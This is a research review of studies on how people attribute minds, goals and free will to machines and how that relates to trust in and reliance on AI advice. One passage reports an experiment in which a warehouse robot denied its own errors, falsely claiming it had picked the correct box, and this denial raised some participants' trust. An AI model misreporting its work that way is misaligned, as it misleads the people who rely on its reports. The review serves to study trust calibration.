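People are therefore slightly inclined to attribute free will to a machine that is a working copy of themselves, but less inclined to attribute it to other machines. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) cites five studies to support the claim that adults generally don't attribute free will to robots.

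Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 people in Spain about John, who sits in his self-driving car. In one version, John touches the steering wheel, and the question is whether he acted freely. In the other, he does not touch it, and the question is "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" Participants attributed free will to the human more than to the machine. Astobiza concludes that the general public does not attribute free will to artificial systems, but the study is too small to settle the question.

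The conclusion does not follow. Astobiza puts the sample's margin of error at 20%, and a convenience sample may also differ from the public in ways that a margin of error doesn't measure. The difference between John and the car shows only that fewer people said yes for the car, and many may still have done so. Some may also have taken "freely" to mean that nobody was steering, in which case their "yes" meant only that the car drove itself.

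### Three senses of having a goal

Saying that a machine has a goal can mean three things. An assigned objective is one that somebody gave the machine. Steering means that the machine works towards an outcome and still tends to reach it when something is in the way. Felt wanting means that the machine wants the outcome and would feel something about getting or missing it. The table applies these three senses to a thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent, which is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

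| | Assigned objective | Steering | Felt wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep the room at 20 °C | Runs the heating for longer if a window is open, but can do nothing else | No |
| Chess program | Win the game | Finds a new plan when the opponent blocks the old one, within the rules of chess | No |
| AI agent fixing a software bug | Make the program work | Reads the error message, tries another repair, looks up what it does not know | Disputed, and most people doubt it |

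An assigned objective depends on the people who made or use the machine, so a thermostat with a broken sensor still has the objective of keeping the room at 20 degrees, though it no longer does anything to achieve it. Steering depends on how the machine behaves, which anyone can test by adding obstacles, and it comes in degrees. A working thermostat has one response to one kind of disturbance, the chess program has a vast number of responses but only within chess, and the agent can change its method, its tools and the order of its steps. No test with obstacles can detect felt wanting, because a system could get round every obstacle without feeling anything.

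The phrase "goals of its own" also raises the question of where a goal comes from. The thermostat's target comes entirely from its user. An AI agent gets its task from a user and its general tendencies from the developer's training. It then sets intermediate goals that nobody specified, such as finding out which file causes an error, so in that limited respect it already has goals of its own. Whether it would pursue anything without a task is a different question, closer to what this report calls autonomy.

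Researchers can study how a system selects goals without deciding whether it wants anything. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models, like people, had to choose their own goals in a controlled environment. The models differed from one another in how they chose, and none matched the range of human exploration. The paper also notes that people increasingly ask AI which goals to pursue, as well as how to reach them. Someone might therefore believe that a chatbot has no goals and still let it choose their own, without contradiction, because a system can suggest a goal without wanting anything itself.

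Questionnaires rarely separate these senses. Sytsma and Snater asked participants to rate whether the duplicate would have "goals and ambitions". "Ambitions" suggests felt wanting, but a participant could agree just because they think the duplicate would steer its behavior toward a goal.

### Predicting a machine as if it wanted something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, explain them with examples. A chemist who predicts the behaviour of molecules from the laws of physics takes the physical stance. A driver who expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake takes the design stance, because she relies on what the pedal is for and doesn't need to know about its atoms. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats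 the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

A chess program shows why people use the intentional stance. A decent player can often guess the program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed the undefended queen. Few players could predict the move from the source code, and nobody could do it by calculating the voltages in the chip.

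Marchesi and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how readily people take this stance towards a robot. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story came with a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour (for example, that it was calibrating) and a mental one (that it was curious), and participants moved a slider towards the one they found more plausible. Overall, they leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanations, but they also chose a substantial number of mental ones.

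The researchers found it hard to write sentences that sounded purely mechanical. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without seeing the pictures or knowing that the sentences were about a robot. The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, not far below the midpoint. The researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs.

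A more basic limitation is that moving the slider towards one explanation means moving it away from the other, although a person may accept both. The slider also records which description people prefer, and Marchesi and colleagues point out that people may treat a robot *as if* it had mental states without attributing any to it. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which develops the measurement further, cites research linking the attribution of mental states to robots with greater acceptance and trust. If some participants in such studies described robots in mental terms only for convenience, the link doesn't show that believing a robot has a mind makes people trust it.

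A chess player can say "it wants my queen", move the queen to safety, and then say that the program wants nothing. These statements are consistent because they use "wants" in different senses. The first is a prediction that the program will direct its moves toward capturing the queen, and it would be wrong if the program went on to ignore the queen. The second denies that the program feels any desire, which no move on the board could disprove.

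Dennett would have disagreed with part of this, because he held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour in detail. On that view, the program really does want the queen. But the player can accept this and still deny that the program feels anything, so the disagreement is about how to use the word "want" and doesn't affect where the player should move the queen.

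The same ambiguity affects research on language models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, made three short videos based on Dennett's stances, presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. They showed 470 US adults one video or none, then asked how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to having intentions and feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups did. A higher rating for "having intentions" could mean that they expected more purposeful behaviour or that they imagined an inner life.

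Even if a machine feels no desire, it is a mistake to conclude that it will not adjust its behavior to reach a goal. Flanagan and Kushnir describe a study in which adults expected no such adjustment from a robot. Adults and children aged five to seven heard about either a robot that always played science games because it was programmed to, or a child who always played them because he liked them. They then predicted what would happen if the science game was broken, or if a playmate disliked science games and cried when she had to play them. Adults expected the human child to take the crying playmate into account, but they expected the robot to continue with its science game in both cases. The children in the study expected the robot to switch when the game was broken, and were evenly divided about whether it would switch for the crying playmate.

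The adults' answers were reasonable for the robot in the story, since they knew only that it had a program for playing science games. The same expectation would be wrong for an AI agent that tries another way of fixing a bug when the first is blocked. In their account, Flanagan and Kushnir do not say whether the adults who expected the robot to carry on were also the most convinced that it wanted nothing. To find out whether people infer rigid behaviour from a lack of feeling, researchers would have to ask the same people whether a system wants anything and what it will do when something gets in its way.

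## Whether seeing a mind in AI makes people take its advice

Researchers commonly worry that people who see a mind in AI will trust it too much. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how simulated users come to attribute minds to chatbots, states as background that people who see a mind in AI are "more prone to overreliance and emotional dependence". *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a more cautious claim, that perceiving mental states in AI "might foster" over-reliance on its advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats humanlike language as the most fundamental of the language model features that contribute to over-reliance.

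It is a short step from this worry to the idea that people who deny AI a mind are safer. That argument has three premises:

1. People who see a mind in an AI accept its advice more often than people who do not.
2. They accept it more often because they see a mind in it.
3. The extra advice they accept does more harm than good.

The first premise is vague, because people attribute thinking to machines much more readily than feeling, and the two may affect trust differently. The third premise depends on how good the AI is, as the example of Ana and Ben showed.

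### Advice with ChatGPT's name on it

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested the first premise in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

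Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and their average rating was 59. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and hope, and their average rating was 12. About half of the participants gave their ratings before answering the population questions, and the rest afterwards.

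When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants accepted it 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT accepted it more often. Among people who attributed little feeling to it, acceptance was about three percentage points higher for every ten extra points of intelligence they attributed to it. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT accepted its advice somewhat less often, although this result only just reached statistical significance in the main planned analysis.

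Colombatto and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between how conscious people rated ChatGPT and how much they took its advice. Even with a larger sample, they could not tell whether the true correlation was slightly negative or zero. They did find strong evidence against a positive correlation, since the data were about 50 times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. One possible reason is that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to attribute more experience and more intelligence to it, and these may have had opposite effects on advice-taking. The researchers suggest that people may see an AI with emotions as volatile or biased, but they did not test this.

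The more often participants used companion apps such as Replika, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT, but the less of its advice they took.

For this task, the first premise holds if "mind" means intelligence, but not if it means consciousness or feeling. Believing a system is intelligent, however, is close to having a belief about how accurate it is.

### Reported trust and behaviour

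The questionnaire results alone would have supported the worry. Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation with reported trust on the population task was weaker, at 0.11, and the evidence for it was inconclusive.

Participants who reported more trust in ChatGPT tended to follow its advice more. The correlation was 0.41 when the trust question was about ChatGPT's advice in general and 0.58 when it was about the population task. But participants answered both questions at the end of the experiment, so some may have judged their trust by remembering how often they had followed the advice. A correlation of 0.41 is also low enough that reported trust could rise with something that has no effect on advice-taking, such as general goodwill towards the system.

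In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) found a similar gap between reported trust and behaviour. People worked towards a joint goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human agent. They reported more trust in the more humanlike agents, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it.

People can also keep relying on AI that they say they don't trust, as the interviews with computer science students suggested. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A chatbot had given one of them, an American medical student, an invented figure in a conversation about investing, but he did not become more cautious afterwards. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Many others also found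 errors acceptable given what AI helped them do.

People who report more trust in an AI may be less likely to check its work. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the system made less use of the underlying evidence when deciding (a correlation of −0.29). That could matter a good deal for calibration, since checking the evidence is one of the few ways to find out that an answer is wrong.

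### Accepting more advice without judging it better

Colombatto and colleagues measured how much advice people took, but their results do not show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers (62.7%). After seeing the advice, participants were right 63.1% of the time, which is not a reliable improvement.

The two sources were equally accurate, so when they disagreed, the advice was right about half the time. Someone who accepted all of it would have scored almost the same as someone who accepted none. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT therefore switched to right answers more often and, very likely, to wrong answers more often by about the same amount.

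In another experiment, people often followed an adviser that was less accurate than they were. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone warfare with 135 participants. They saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

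The published averages from both experiments are enough to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong advice. The estimates below cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's own answer. They assume that people kept their answer when ChatGPT agreed with them, and that the drone participants' first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall.

| | Advice right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
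|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country populations (Colombatto and colleagues) | 50% | 60% | 57% | 50% | 51% |
| Drone simulation (Holbrook and colleagues) | 28% | 72% | 53% | 72% | 54% |

In the population task, people accepted right advice barely more often than wrong advice, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.07. In the drone simulation, d′ was about 0.5, slightly better than in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Participants in the simulation could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points because they accepted far too much advice from a robot that was guessing.

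Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give in to it. This belief made little difference to accuracy in the population task, but it would usually have reduced accuracy here.

The population task also makes it hard to say what good calibration would have been. A real chatbot would almost certainly do much better than 62.5% on questions about which country has more people. Participants who accepted most of the advice because they thought it came from ChatGPT were reasoning sensibly, but the label was false. They also had little chance to discover that the advice was less accurate than the label suggested, because they got no feedback on whether answers were correct. Participants who received better advice did not accept significantly more of it, and acceptance was no lower in the second half of the task than in the first.

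The researchers have published their raw data, so others could check whether people who attribute more intelligence or feeling to ChatGPT are better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. But each participant faced only about 15 disagreements, so individual scores would be very imprecise.

### Which comes first, the mind or the trust?

The second premise is that seeing a mind in AI causes people to accept its advice. The population experiment cannot establish this because the researchers measured beliefs about ChatGPT without changing them, and good experiences with ChatGPT may have caused both the beliefs and the advice-taking.

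Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that good output can raise both perceived intelligence and reported trust. They showed people translations in a plain-text interface with no face, voice or personality. Some translations were easy to read, and others kept more of the original. For simple stories, people who saw the more faithful translations rated the system as more intelligent, attributed more humanlike planning and understanding to it, and trusted it more. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, where the differences are harder to spot, they found no reliable effect.

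A person's general tendency to see minds in non-human things seems to matter less. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) reports near-zero correlations between this tendency and reliance on language models that wrote in either standard American English or a minority group's dialect or slang. But the tendency covers many kinds of things, and someone who sees intentions in the weather may not see any in a chatbot.

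### Changing the perceived mind

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) is the best-known early attempt to change how much mind people see in a machine. In the study, 100 people used a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. They rated the mental capacities of the ordinary car at 2.6 out of 10, the plain self-driving car at 5.9 and Iris at 7.3.

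The researchers then staged an almost unavoidable crash. Iris's passengers startled less than those in the plain self-driving car, and their heart rates rose less. The researchers counted this calmness as behavioural trust and combined it with questionnaire answers into an overall score, which was higher for Iris. On the questionnaire alone, the difference between the two self-driving cars was not significant (p = .14), although the researchers write in their discussion that people reported more trust in Iris. Calmness is also an odd measure of trust, because a friendly voice might soothe passengers without making them more confident in the car's driving, and passengers whose hearts race may still let the car drive.

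In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) measured people's decisions in two games played with bots for money. In the dictator game, the player receives some money and decides how much to give to a partner who can do nothing in return, so the gift measures altruism. In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the player sends and the partner decides how much to send back. The player should send a lot if they expect the partner to share, and keep the money if they expect nothing back.

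In the last of a series of experiments, 150 people read descriptions of bots that varied in whether the bot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control. People gave more in the dictator game to bots described as able to feel pain, whether or not the bots could plan. They sent more in the trust game to bots described as able to plan and control themselves, whether or not the bots could feel pain. The researchers changed only the description, so this is good evidence that such beliefs can change behaviour.

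People's willingness to send money to a bot is weaker evidence about whether they would take its advice. Someone who sends it money trusts it to choose to repay, while someone who takes its advice about populations trusts it to know the answer. The description of agency also included self-control, which Weisman and colleagues found that people tend to group with conscience and social emotions. A bot described as having self-control may therefore seem like a fair partner as well as a clever one.

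People's trust in a machine can depend more on whether it seems to be on their side than on how capable it seems. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, ran a trust game with 400 US residents. They described the other player as a human or an AI, with a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. They also described it as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. They use "warmth" to mean this difference in motives. Each participant could send the other player up to ten tokens, worth a penny each.

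| | Friendly motives | Selfish motives |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.3 tokens | 4.9 tokens |
| AI | 6.3 tokens | 3.5 tokens |

The described motives changed the number of tokens people sent to an AI by nearly three, twice as much as for a human. The described skill made a difference of less than one token. These participants trusted an AI less if its mind seemed to have selfish goals, whereas the common worry is that seeing a mind in an AI makes people trust it more. Some of the effect may have come from the words "partner" and "opponent", which can change how people play regardless of what they believe about the other player. Because both versions described the AI as having goals, the experiment can't show how much people would have sent to an AI without any.

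In an earlier robot experiment, *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, perceived warmth also predicted reported trust, but perceived anthropomorphism did not.

Whether people think a robot can feel may matter most after it makes a mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, recruited 400 people to check the boxes a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked three wrong boxes out of ten, except in a control group, where it made no errors. After each error it apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or stayed silent, depending on the group. Before the task, participants rated the robot's agency and experience.

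The more experience people attributed to the robot, the more trust they reported after it apologized. Attributed agency made no detectable difference to how well any of the responses worked. People who attributed more experience also reported more trust after a denial, which is worrying because the robot was falsely claiming to have picked the correct box. The researchers conclude that attributed experience makes denials more effective. Their data support this less well than the result for apologies, because the link between attributed experience and trust was not significantly stronger after a denial than after silence.

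This experiment comes closest to showing that seeing feeling in a machine leads people to misjudge it, since the robot was no more reliable after apologizing. But the researchers measured only reported trust, and participants had to check every box anyway, so the experiment could not test whether people would let a bad box through because the robot seemed sincere.

### Humanlike design changes several beliefs at once

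Most designers who want a machine to seem humanlike give it a face, a name or a friendly manner, and any of these can make it seem both more capable and more able to feel. A voice that pauses thoughtfully, for example, may suggest both reasoning and mood, because the two occur together in people.

In an earlier experiment, Oudah and colleagues tested 730 people's responses to six robot faces ranging from mechanical to human. The more human faces generally got higher ratings for both agency and experience. Average ratings of experience explained 91% of the differences between faces in dictator-game gifts, and average ratings of agency explained 65% of the differences in the trust game. Each figure rests on only six averages, one per face, and the researchers point out that attractiveness could have influenced both the ratings and the money. They therefore followed up with written descriptions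 that varied agency and experience separately. When people had a description, the face no longer made a detectable difference to how much money they sent.

An experimenter who changes only the face or voice may miss two real effects because they cancel out. Suppose a warmer voice makes a chatbot seem more intelligent, which raises acceptance of its advice by six percentage points, but also more emotional, which lowers acceptance by six. The experimenter will find no change and may conclude that perceived mind doesn't matter. If a different voice made the first effect larger, the experimenter would conclude that seeing a mind increases trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which presenting an adviser as humanlike affected advice-taking only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed.

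The questionnaires can also make results harder to interpret. Waytz and colleagues measured how much of a mind passengers saw in the car by averaging their answers about how smart it was, how well it could feel what was happening around it, and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route. We can't tell from that average which belief calmed the passengers. They could also have taken "feel" to mean only that the car detected other cars.

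The largest recent experiment on humanlike design found no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name, wrote informally at varying speed, and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

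People rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. They did not trust it more, either on the questionnaire or in a trust game with real money, where they sent almost identical amounts to the two versions. The data were precise enough to rule out all but a small effect on the money sent. Results for individual countries were less certain, but Brazilians reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one version.

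The humanlike design had no significant effect on ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence or consciousness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why trust stayed the same, which would fit the results on country populations. Most users also seem to treat "humanlike" and "has a mind" as different ideas. In an earlier part of the research, 1,100 people in ten countries explained what had made a chatbot seem human or not, and 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

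However, participants in the trust game were told that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's results suggest that people are especially wary of an AI with selfish motives, so this may have cancelled out any trust built up by a friendly chat about food.

Two meta-analyses cited in *Talking body* do find a positive average effect of anthropomorphism. One covered 78 studies of robots and found a medium-sized effect on perceived trust. The other covered 108 samples of customers dealing with robots, chatbots and other AI. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, conclude from their own reading of the literature that the effect is inconsistent, often small, and mostly limited to what people report. The two conclusions are compatible if humanlike design mainly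 changes how people answer questionnaires.

### Experiments in which the adviser's accuracy varied

Carter and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on humanlike design that measured calibration itself. In a submarine simulator, 98 students identified ships with help from a system named SAM, which was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. Its voice either stayed in a monotone, rose and fell at random, or rose when SAM was wrong and fell when it was right.

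The humanoid face seemed more human than the lens, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected reported trust or how accurately students used SAM's advice. A random rise and fall also made the voice seem more human without improving either. Students did better only when the tone signalled SAM's errors. It signalled every one, a much better warning than any real system could provide, so the size of the benefit is a poor guide to what ordinary voice assistants could achieve. The comparison with the random tone is more useful, because both voices sounded human and only the informative one helped.

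| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How they measured trust | Whether the system's accuracy varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | A self-driving car's name and voice | Questionnaire, heart rate and startle | No |
| Oudah and colleagues | A bot's face or described capacities | Money sent | No, it gave no advice |
| Samson and Zaleskiewicz | Described motives and skill | Money sent | No, only the described skill |
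| Esterwood and Robert | A robot's response to its errors | Questionnaire | Only between the error-free group and the rest |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | A chatbot's style and warmth | Questionnaire and money sent | No |
| Kulms and Kopp | Human-likeness and advice quality | Questionnaire and advice taken | Yes |
| Carter and colleagues | A system's face and tone of voice | Questionnaire and correct use of advice | Yes, with visibility |

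In the two experiments where accuracy varied, making the system look more human did not change how people used its advice. But neither team told people whether the system could think or feel, so the results don't settle whether beliefs about that affect how well people calibrate their trust.

Testing whether seeing a mind in AI helps people judge its advice would require counting how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this for explanations and sources in AI answers. Among their 308 participants, supporting explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. If a description of an AI's mind has the same effect as the explanations, people who believe it will take more advice without getting better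 at spotting the AI's mistakes.

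## Whether beliefs about ability explain miscalibration better than beliefs about mind

People can misjudge when to trust an AI for reasons unrelated to whether they think it has feelings or free will. Someone who is certain that a chatbot has no feelings or desires may still expect it to get an easy question right because it has just got a hard one right. This inference works well for people, since someone who can solve a quadratic equation can nearly always add two fractions. If the order of difficulty is different for an AI, the same inference leads people to rely on it too much for some tasks and too little for others.

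### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. In their model, an observer assumes that one underlying ability determines how well an AI does across a field such as mathematics. The observer also judges how hard a problem is for the AI partly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

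Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong one would solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one 80% and 20%. If the AI solves a hard problem, the odds that it is strong rise to three to one (60 to 20), and its expected success on easy problems rises from 87.5% to about 91%. If it fails an easy problem instead, the odds are four to one that it is weak, and its expected success on hard problems drops from 40% to 28%. These inferences would be sound for a student, but if the AI's success doesn't depend on how hard people find a problem, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

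To see whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. They then paid 911 people to predict how likely ChatGPT was to solve particular problems. The average prediction was 80%, very close to its actual score, but people predicted about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Their trust would have looked well calibrated in a survey that asked only one question about ChatGPT's mathematical ability, even though it was too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones.

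Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done. As problems got harder, their predictions fell about twice as steeply as the predictions for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics, rather than a tendency to only half project human difficulty onto AI. The most optimistic tenth of the second group, who expected about as much of people as the first group expected of ChatGPT, had almost the same slope as the first group. Participants expected ChatGPT to beat the average person at every level of difficulty, so they did not think of it as just another person, but they still judged the problems' difficulty by human standards.

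Some participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised a prediction about another. Their expectations rose more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, though the difference after failures was smaller.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to a bank of answers checked by humans. When it picks the wrong match, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. Among those who saw the more reasonable errors, 49%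 then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. This is harder to call a misjudgment than the result of the mathematics experiment, because the parents had seen only Dewey's failures, even though most of its answers were useful.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against projection. In the experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a correct diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but it made little difference whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents).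 On a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI did fall somewhat more after easy errors. Reliable evidence of projection was therefore limited to the questionnaire, although the experiment could have missed a small effect on bids.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's if they can see those differences clearly. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation and without needing an opinion about whether it has a mind.

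### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would lead people to revise them. It predicted revisions more often after wrong answers than after right ones (46% against 32%).

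Some of these generalisations were badly wrong. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out a football player's position after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable model can therefore produce worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided evenly among them, a third of the answers will then be wrong.

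They also scored eight real models on how well their answers matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57 out of 1, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. It scored worst for users who required 99% confidence, but the scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also came from a statistical model of people's expectations rather than from people deciding when to use AI, so they are weak evidence that better models are more dangerous when the stakes are high.

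In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, Rambachan says "language models often seem so human" and suggests that people generalise about them as they do about one another. The survey can't confirm this because participants judged only language models. Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison with predictions about people is better evidence.

Expectations also carry over between very different tasks. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the researchers had set a separate accuracy for each task. These estimates were the main predictor of whether people accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. The paper is inconsistent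 about whether people's self-confidence also mattered after controlling for these estimates.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

People also use how an AI writes to judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers and explanations from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

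In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than people could get from the text.

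People also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers selected them to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence, and two of the models got only 50% and 55% right. Someone with an accurate idea of how these models usually performed could have looked overconfident on these questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. The shortest were about nine words long and stated the answer and how sure the model was, while the longest typically ran to between 64 and 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who explains something at length often knows the subject, but a language model can write just as much in support of a wrong answer. The researchers did not test whether length was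 persuasive because people took it as a sign of knowledge.

Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low, brought people's estimates closer to the truth and made them better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

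### Rejecting algorithms and preferring them

The debate about whether people trust machines too little or too much predates chatbots. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported what became known as algorithm aversion. As *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises it, people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

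Later researchers have mostly treated algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation as responses to different conditions. Anthis and colleagues list several conditions that matter, including whether people can override the algorithm and whether someone has described it as a novice or an expert. Pal and colleagues note that the same person may show aversion in one context and appreciation in another.

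Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain the conflict, because it could lead people to reject an algorithm that fails at something easy and rely too much on one that succeeds at something hard. They did not test this against the original experiments, and the bids in the diagram experiment count somewhat against it. Trust can be well or poorly calibrated under either label.

### Wanting to use AI without thinking it capable

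Beliefs about ability do not fully explain how people use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's factual knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions. They found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, the opposite of what most people they surveyed expected. Among 1,006 US adults, those who got ten fewer answers right on a 25-question test favoured AI over a human by about one point more on a seven-point scale, for tasks such as inventing a recipe or writing a funny story.

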